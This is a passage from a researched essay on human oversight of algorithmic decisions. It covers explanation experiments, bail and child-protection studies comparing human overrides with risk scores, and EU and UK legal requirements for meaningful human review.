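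*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot can produce a long explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one, so length is a bad guide to the quality of the answer.

### Four ways of explaining a lottery

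Researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, among them Olesja Lammert, Kirsten Thommes, Christian Schütze, Birte Richter and Britta Wrede, have studied which explanations get people to follow advice and whether this depends on how people feel. In early laboratory work, they induced anxiety or happiness in participants and tried to correct its effects on a risky choice. According to Lammert, only six participants changed their decision after the system's explanation.

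Most of the programme uses the same task, a series of lotteries that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury devised to measure how much risk people like to take. People see ten pairs of lotteries. With the usual prizes, lottery A pays €2.00 or €1.60 and lottery B pays €3.85 or €0.10, and the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the tenth. Each person marks where she would switch from A to B. B is first worth more on average in the fifth pair, at about €1.98 against €1.80 for A, so someone who cares only about the average switches there. A cautious person reasonably switches later.

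In the largest experiment, which ran from December 2022 to January 2023, Lammert and colleagues had 742 people in Europe and North America choose a switching point. Floka, a virtual robot head, then recommended one, and the participants chose again, with real money at stake. The recommendation came from the participant's answers to eleven questions about attitudes to risk. The explanation varied at random between five groups. The percentages leave out people whose first choice already matched the advice:

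| Explanation | What Floka told people | Moved towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | Three arguments based on their answers | 61.5% |
| Emotional | Their current emotions could bias their choice | 60.6% |
| Transparent | Every answer and its effect on the result | 58.1% |
| Authoritarian | Any other decision would be inappropriate | 57.9% |
| None | Only that the advice came from their profile | 50.7% |

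The differences are uncertain. The gap between the guided explanation and no explanation has a rough 95% interval of −1 to 22 percentage points. After adjusting for people's first choices, age, education and other factors, Lammert and colleagues found that people who got the guided explanation were 11% more likely to take the advice than those who got none. No other explanation made a significant difference.

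Among the people who moved towards the advice, those without an explanation ended up closest to it, at 0.66 steps away on average, compared with 0.88 for the guided group and 1.24 for the transparent group. Lammert and colleagues take this as a sign that people sometimes rely more on advice without an explanation. Randomisation makes the full groups comparable, but the people who followed the advice in each group may still differ. If explanations persuade some reluctant people to move part of the way, the average distance among followers will grow even though nobody has become less willing to follow.

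People's trust in Floka did not match their behaviour. Among those who took the advice, people who got no explanation reported more trust than those who got a guided, emotional or authoritarian one.

The result for the authoritarian explanation may not hold in an emergency. Lammert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed a robot more often when it described its expertise than when it gave no explanation. *Does Tone Matter?* (2026), a study of route recommendations for public transport, found that people in urgent situations liked humorous and empathetic explanations less than neutral or authoritative ones, although people who like an explanation's tone may not follow the advice.

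### What a lottery can't show

The lottery experiments measure compliance, but they can't show whether a participant was right to reject the advice. The chances of each prize are on the screen, so the advice doesn't correct anyone's beliefs about them. It concerns how much risk to accept, which for the loan officer would mean her threshold. Eleven questions give only a crude estimate of someone's taste for risk, and a participant who keeps her first choice may have a better sense of her own taste than the questionnaire can provide.

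The experiment also included no deliberately wrong advice, so it couldn't test over-reliance, which Lammert and colleagues acknowledge they did not address. The success of the guided explanation is therefore hard to interpret. When the recommended choice was risky, Floka's first two arguments were designed to make people more willing to take risks. This is closer to persuasion than to an account of how the software reached its answer. People may have followed the guided explanation because it was easier to understand than the full list, or because it was more persuasive.

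The same limit applies to the programme's work on emotion. *Human Emotions in AI Explanations* (Thommes, Lammert and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to test whether explanations work differently for emotionally aroused people. Calm people followed advice that came with no explanation, while highly aroused people responded best to the guided explanation. There was no similar pattern for how pleasant people felt. Agitated people may have less attention to spare, so a short explanation could suit them better than a long one or none.

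The researchers did not assign participants their levels of arousal, so arousal may reflect other differences between people. According to Lammert's dissertation, the researchers also split the participants into two groups at the median, which can put people with nearly the same level of arousal in opposite groups.

*Between excitement and composure*, a 2026 press release from Paderborn University, describes a follow-up experiment in which 73 people pictured emotional situations and then worked on either a solvable or an unsolvable task. The researchers measured their heart rates and asked how they felt. People with high or low arousal were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation than moderately aroused people. Splitting participants at the median would hide this U-shape, because moderately aroused people would fall into both groups. But 73 people is a small sample for establishing the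 shape of a curve, and the experiment could not show whether the moderately aroused were being more careful or just more stubborn.

### Angry and frightened users

Lammert (2025), in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, studied anger, which is common when people deal with machines. Some online participants first read an instruction to stay neutral, objective and analytical during the experiment, while others got no instruction. Lammert then made everyone angry and gave them advice about lotteries with a guided explanation, an emotional explanation or no explanation.

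Angry people relied more on the advice when it came with either explanation. The instruction also increased reliance, and combining it with an explanation seemed to increase it further. Lammert sees this as a promising way to support emotional users in areas such as clinical care and air traffic control.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. If the instruction made people more analytical, they should have followed good advice more and bad advice less, but the experiment could detect only the increase in following good advice. An instruction that makes an angry doctor accept more recommendations would be dangerous if some of them were wrong. Since every participant was angry, the experiment also can't show whether the explanations would have affected calm people differently.

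Only Richter and colleagues' 2025 study of 24 students included a plainly wrong explanation, and it did so accidentally. The students first relived a frightening event (15 of them) or a happy one (9). An agent then explained how each of their questionnaire answers affected its estimate of their willingness to take risks. Because of a programming error, it explained one answer, about attitudes to the future, the wrong way round for most students. The two groups remembered about equally many of the answers the agent had mentioned, but 80% of the frightened group afterwards agreed with the wrong explanation, compared with 44% of the happy group.

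The direction of the difference fits appraisal theory, which links fear with uncertainty, and the pattern would be worrying if it held for judges or doctors. The evidence is weak, though. The comparison is between 12 of 15 students and 4 of 9, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if mood made no difference. If two more happy students had agreed, the figures would have been 80% and 67%. Richter and colleagues also picked out this answer from a chart of all ten, and their test found no significant evidence that the effect of mood differed between answers.

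Students who agreed with a wrong explanation may not have been fooled by it, either. The researchers asked them how each answer had affected the agent's estimate, so a student who remembered what the agent had told her would "agree" with the wrong explanation even if she had noticed the mistake. Richter and colleagues offer another possibility, that frightened students remembered their attitude to the future as gloomier than they had reported before the fear induction.

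The explanations also provoked emotional reactions. Software that reads facial expressions detected bursts of arousal in almost 60% of the students when the agent explained how their gender affected the estimate of their willingness to take risks. Being female, for example, lowered the estimate. The more bursts an explanation set off, the less likely the student was to understand it correctly. The arousal may not have caused the misunderstanding, since some explanations may be both upsetting and hard to follow.

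## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A loan officer who overrides a score may be prejudiced, frightened or tired, but she may also be right. The model uses only the facts in its database, while she has the file, her phone call with the applicant and her memory of hundreds of other applicants. Employers who require a human reviewer are partly counting on this knowledge to outweigh the ways feelings and social pressure can mislead her.

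### What feelings might add

The feelings that lead a person to override an algorithm could be part of what that person knows. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the body reproduces some of the feeling that followed similar past choices, steering people away from bad options before they have worked out why. He called these feelings somatic markers. In the best-known test, players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid more per card but lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck, and to avoid it, before they could explain what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes involved in emotion did not show this reaction and kept drawing from the losing decks. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually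 say which decks were better, so the feeling may not have come before the knowledge.

Michel Pham and colleagues reported in 2012 that people they had led to trust their feelings made better predictions on subjects including film takings and the weather, but only when they knew something about the subject. Pham's explanation is that a feeling can sum up a lot of half-remembered information, so an officer who feels uneasy about a file may have recognised a pattern that she can't put into words.

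Damasio's players saw the result of every card they drew, but the loan officer doesn't find out whether the applicants she rejects would have repaid. If her unease about a certain kind of applicant is mistaken and she always rejects such applicants, she will have no repayment records to check it against.

The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions such as compassion and indignation help people notice moral features of a risk, including whether those who bear it agreed to it and whether it is fairly distributed. A predicted 50% chance of default doesn't include this information. If Roeser is right, some overrides are justified even though they don't improve predictions.

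### Why overrides are hard to judge

To show that overrides improve predictions, a lender would need evidence that its officers predict better than the model when they override it. But it can observe repayment only for the people it lent to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the officers' decisions determine which outcomes the lender can observe.

Comparisons between officers and models also mislead when one is stricter than the other. Suppose the model would approve 80% of applicants, of whom 12% would default, and an officer approves 60%, of whom 9% default. If the model had approved only the 60% it rated safest, and 7% of them would have defaulted, then the officer is worse than the model at judging risk. Her default rate is lower than the model's original 12% only because she approved fewer people. A fair test compares the two at the same approval rate.

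### Bail judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by adding up points for criminal history, age and similar facts. It then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers had a clear standard for judging their decisions.

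The method works like this:

1. The court assigned judges to shifts in a way that had nothing to do with the defendants, so judges on comparable shifts saw comparable people.
2. Take everyone whose score was low enough for the algorithm to recommend release, which was 84.5% of cases. No single judge released all of them, but some came close. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those she released, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The answer, 13.8%, estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm alone had decided whom to release.
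3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but wants to release more of them, will match it in step 4. A difference in that step therefore reflects skill in judging risk, not leniency.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

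The estimate that 90% of judges did worse is fairly sturdy. It rose to 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and it was at least 87% when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case beyond that. Most of this precision comes from the random assignment of judges. If the researchers had relied only on best-case and worst-case assumptions about the people judges detained, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

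The comparison with random release is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 97%. The method also has the odd implication that detained defendants would have had a lower misconduct rate than those released. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, but the method estimates a rate of 14.7% if judges had released everybody. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among those detained would have been only about 9%. Fitting the line another way gives 13.5% for everybody, which implies an implausible 2% among those detained. Judges probably detained many people who were no riskier than those they released, but the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

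About a third of the judges were racially fairer than the algorithm, in that their release rates differed less between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it, so giving up accuracy for racial fairness doesn't explain the other judges' poor results.

### What the better judges did differently

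The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others. They also did not clearly differ in experience, sex, race, political party or whether they had been prosecutors, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Judges' results were fairly stable, and their results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half.

The better and worse judges treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were more inclined to detain people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant had threatened a victim. They also required money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the better judges relied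 more on conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. In a survey answered by 28 judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and whether the defendant could pay.

The researchers counted a judge as worse than the algorithm only if the probability that she did worse was at least 90%, so the "better" group includes some judges who probably did worse. The real differences between good and bad judges may therefore be larger than the differences between these groups.

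Angelova and colleagues tested whether the extra information helped by training a model to copy each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges did better than their model, and the worse judges did worse than theirs. The extra information therefore seems to have helped the better judges, while the worse ones would have improved by following their own usual habits more consistently. *Man and machine* describes a similar earlier result, in which a model trained to imitate judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did.

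The review also cites Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it rests on weaker assumptions and supports a much weaker claim.

### After a violent case

Angelova and colleagues also looked at judges' decisions just after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a crime such as homicide or rape while on pretrial release. Such crimes are rare, and another judge had usually released that defendant, so the case gave judges little reason to think the next defendant was more dangerous.

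Over the next four shifts, judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower, and by the fourth shift it was back to normal. The rate fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white ones. The drop was mainly among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges and hardly changed among the better ones, though this difference is only borderline given the wide margins of error.

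The researchers' explanation is that a vivid recent event comes to mind easily and so seems more likely to happen again. Fear of blame, which probably also influenced bail decisions in Kentucky, would fit the pattern too, because the case reminds judges that people may criticize their own releases. The study recorded neither what judges felt nor how risky they thought each defendant was, so it can't show whether they saw defendants as riskier or became less willing to accept risk. Either way, the quick return to normal suggests that judges learned nothing lasting about risk.

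### A judge who did better than the recommendation

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail cases in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation for a random selection of defendants. The judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature.

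Random selection gets around part of the missing-outcomes problem. There are two kinds of mistake, releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaves and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved. Let D be the share of defendants from whom the judge demands cash, F the share whom the judge releases on a signature and who misbehave, and B the share of all defendants who would misbehave if released on a signature. Of those who have to pay, B − F would have misbehaved, so the judge demanded cash needlessly from D − (B − F). Adding the F wrongly released gives

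share of mistakes = D + 2F − B

Researchers can test whether advice reduces a judge's mistakes by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge sees it. They don't know what share of all defendants would offend if released, but random selection makes that share about the same with and without the advice, so it cancels out when they compare the two error rates. Suppose the advice raises the share of defendants detained from 25% to 27% and lowers the share who are released and then offend from 10% to 9%. Wrongful releases fall by 1 percentage point, but wrongful detentions rise by 1 point, because only half of the 2-point increase in detentions is accounted for by defendants who would have offended. The total share of mistakes is unchanged, so the judge has become stricter without becoming more accurate.

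In the trial, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's share of mistakes. The algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation, in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. This is mostly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have done neither.

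The judge may have outperformed the algorithm more because of where its cut-off was set than because of its predictions. In cases the judge decided unaided, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge required it in 25.2%. A stricter rule leads to more unnecessary cash bail, however well it ranks people by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing decisions at equal release rates, but the Dane County analysis did not. The trial also followed only one judge, who may have been better than most.

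### The right to adjust an estimate

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers know every right answer. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran in autumn 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted those people's results in a mathematics test. For help, they could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from human participants. The researchers had matched the estimates to be almost identical and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

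When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, 66% chose to use the model. When they could adjust the estimate, the share rose by 7 percentage points, and students felt more confident in their predictions. This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answers.

In Sele and Chugunova's study, students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to make smaller changes. This was true whether the estimates came from the model or from people. Human oversight therefore failed on the estimates that most needed correction. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold for experts with information of their own, since the students had only a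 short profile to go on.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

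People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The results varied widely:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 |
| AI better than people when each works alone | −0.54 |
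| People better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the gap between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

In one set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI, whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was more accurate. When sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The bail results fit this idea, since the judges whose overrides helped were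 the ones who used their extra information well.

However, an employer can't always choose the better of the person and the model. It may lack the outcome data to tell which is better, or the law may require a person to decide. In that case the relevant figure is the gain of 0.64 over people alone. Where a model is already more accurate than its reviewers, the −0.54 suggests that letting them override it reduces accuracy, and this will become more common as models improve.

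### Child-protection workers who caught wrong scores

The best evidence for overrides comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 that predicted later harm. It later discovered that a fault had miscalculated some of the score's inputs, often recording them as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

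Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was wrongly low and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the reports with wrongly low scores and 15% of the others. Staff also resisted some wrongly high scores. Although the county required a supervisor's approval to drop reports labeled highest risk, staff investigated 57% of the reports that had the label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that had it.

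The researchers think it mattered that staff could still look up the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. Someone reading a file full of earlier reports could easily catch a wrong zero in the calculation. But the records wouldn't expose the errors of a model that has the right facts and predicts badly. The study judged the overrides against the correct score and the investigators' decisions, not what later happened to the children, so it doesn't measure how much the overrides improved accuracy.

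A firmer reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that staff tended slightly to follow wrong scores when they needed approval to drop a report, but still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. Racial and income gaps in who was investigated were much smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

People can also override a score by largely ignoring it. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts covering 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, and found only two cases in which a high score changed caseworkers' decisions. When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they said that it relied too much on family history and lacked context. This criticism is often correct, but people can also use it to dismiss any score they dislike.

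### Two trials with children's outcomes

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of about five workers could see a score for some families but not others. The score used only past records to predict the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, while the workers also knew what the latest caller had reported.

When teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams still investigated about 30% of children. They chose better among children with similar scores and, surprisingly, did not investigate more of those with high scores. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. Notes from their meetings mention siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often, so the score may have let them spend less time on old records and more on the new report.

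Another visit also doesn't always help a child at high risk. If a caseworker already visits the family every week, one more investigation may change little, and a team that ignores a score of 19 for that reason hasn't misjudged the risk.

Grimon and Mills couldn't let the algorithm decide by itself, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They knew the outcome where workers in the comparison group had made the same choice as this rule. Where those workers had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed in the algorithm's favour that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, estimated harm was slightly higher under the algorithm alone than with the teams that had the score, but the difference could easily be chance. The algorithm alone would also have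 investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, describe another randomised trial, which covered 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. There was no sign that the score widened racial gaps.

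Both trials are good evidence that a score can help people decide, but weaker evidence that people improve on the score, because neither had a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Still, the child-protection workers, unlike the laboratory students, had important information that the model didn't have.

### When accuracy is not the only aim

Bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied is unusual because the law gives judges a single aim. They note that sentencing judges may pursue several aims, which makes it harder to tell when an override is a mistake. Suppose a judge shortens a man's sentence because his daughter is dying. His risk of committing another crime is unchanged, and the judge may agree with the algorithm's estimate of it. If he reoffends, a study that counts only new crimes will count the override as an error, though the judge knowingly accepted the risk for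 a reason the score was never meant to measure. Roeser has in mind cases like this, where compassion draws attention to something that matters.

Mercy is hard to tell apart from favouritism. A judge may feel compassion more readily for people who remind him of his own family, which would produce the same pattern as selective adherence. Asking him to write down his reason helps only a little, since he can find a good reason for anyone he likes. A better test is whether he shows mercy equally often to people from different groups in similar trouble.

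A person may also have a claim to be heard by whoever decides about her, whether or not her account changes the decision. She can correct a wrong record, and even if she loses she knows that somebody considered her side. But leaving the decision to a human doesn't guarantee that she is heard. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, when workers dropped a report about a family, the family often never learned about it.

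## What the law expects of a human reviewer

European law already gives people some right to be heard. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

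Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It doesn't apply if a loan officer makes the decision, so a lender that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to have an officer review the score. The courts then have to decide how much the officer must do for the decision to count as hers.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made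 the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the score affected OQ significantly because lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse the loan. Calculating such a score is therefore an automated decision, and it is unlawful unless an exception applies.

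The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. That argument is weaker when a lender builds its own model, so it is less clear how far the ruling covers a score that a loan officer sees from the lender's own model.

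A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to be drawing on it strongly. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that loan officers defer to the score. Officers who refuse 285 of 300 flagged applicants may have accepted the recommendations without checking them, or they may have read every file and reached the same conclusion from the same missed payments.

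The finding could also differ between groups of applicants. In the earlier example of selective adherence, officers followed "refuse" recommendations more often for one group than for the other. By the court's reasoning, the score comes closer to deciding the outcome for the first group, though the judges had no such case before them.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the new Article 22A of the UK version, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

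The UK's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender may now automate most loan decisions if it informs applicants, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides a human review on request. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

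The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should look at the case while she can still change the outcome. She should have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts. She must do this for every person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough.

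Employers often fail this test without realising it. The ICO spoke to employers that use automated recruitment tools, and *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most believed the software only supported their managers' decisions. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager has been trained to review all of them. She reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

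Two people who apply for the same job can therefore be in different legal positions. A human chose the green candidate, but the red one's rejection counts as automated. She is entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions but probably won't get them, because the employer thinks a manager rejected her. If a manager rejects someone after a real but hurried review, that person has no right to a second look under these articles. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that human involvement during a decision takes it outside the rules, while human intervention is a remedy that people can request after an automated decision.

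The British approach may reduce lenders' temptation to employ reviewers for show, since they can now admit that they automate refusals. Some temptation remains because hearing complaints costs money.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR and its British version deal mainly with whether a human took part. The EU's 2024 AI Act also describes what a human overseer should be able to do. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration.

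Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the level of risk, how independently the system acts and where people use it. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

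The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available interpretation tools;
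- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For the loan officer, this means at least knowing that 50% is a probability of default, knowing which applicants the model predicts badly, and having a working override button. The provider must make these things possible. Another article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires the officer's overrides to be right more often than the score.

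The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. These areas include many of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

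The word "separately" matters because a second checker who sees the first one's approval may go along with it. Suppose each checker would wrongly accept a false match 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it 4% of the time. If the second checker copies the first one's approval half the time, the rate rises to 12% (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). Even without social pressure, two people can be misled by the same photograph, and separate checks don't prevent that.

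These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, or *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), set both dates. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. They also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding instead.

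### What the rules assume about reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats a reviewer's mistakes as the result of misunderstanding the system or trusting it too much. A reviewer who has information about the system, a warning against trusting it too much and a way to stop it should therefore correct its errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, challenges this kind of optimism. It discusses twelve common but mistaken assumptions, including that reviewers have real authority, that they know what to do, and that people and machines always work better together.

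Several of the paper's cases are more about working conditions than about what reviewers understand. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check debt notices. Their targets rewarded sending more notices, and many went out without a proper check. The EDPS took these cases from earlier reports, so they illustrate how oversight can fail but not how often.

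The rules and the EDPS paper cover the influences discussed so far very unevenly:

| Influence | EU and UK rules | EDPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Article 14 names it; the ICO warns against rubber-stamping | Discusses it at length |
| Blame | No mention | Reviewers may fear the consequences of an override |
| Prejudice | GDPR concerned with discrimination by the software | Reviewers may be biased or have bad intentions |
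| Conformity | Separate checks, for biometric matches only | A second reviewer may be swayed by the first |
| Mood | No mention | No mention, though it covers fatigue and distraction |

Leaving out mood is defensible, since the evidence that passing moods change how people use machine advice is weak. Leaving out blame is harder to justify, given the Kentucky bail results. A warning about automation bias won't help a judge who already thinks the recommendation is wrong but is afraid to depart from it, because she needs to know that she won't be punished for a reasonable override.

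The officer's power to override can even make her position worse. The EDPS draws on the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compares operators of automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, because they absorb the blame when the system fails. If the law gives the officer the power to stop a bad decision, she is the obvious person to hold responsible, even if she had two minutes for each file. The mock jurors reacted this way when they judged a radiologist more harshly if the AI had found what he missed.

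The rules also focus mostly on overreliance. Article 14 warns reviewers about following the output too readily, but not about rejecting good advice. Reviewers often make that second mistake too, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. An officer who heeded the warning by overriding the output more often could make worse decisions while appearing to comply better.

The law has treated prejudice only as a fault in software. The GDPR's preamble mentions the discriminatory effects of automated processing and offers human intervention as one remedy, which assumes that the human will be fairer. In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers moved away from this a little by recognising that the actions of organisations using AI can also cause bias. They allowed those organisations to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct it. A lender might be able to use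 this power to count its officers' overrides by ethnic group, which would help reveal selective adherence. The text doesn't mention overrides, though, so regulators may read it more narrowly.

### Does an oversight rule protect people or excuse bad software?

Ben Green thinks missing clauses are only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies help governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that might not otherwise survive scrutiny, because they reassure people that a human is in charge. Vendors and agencies can then blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong.

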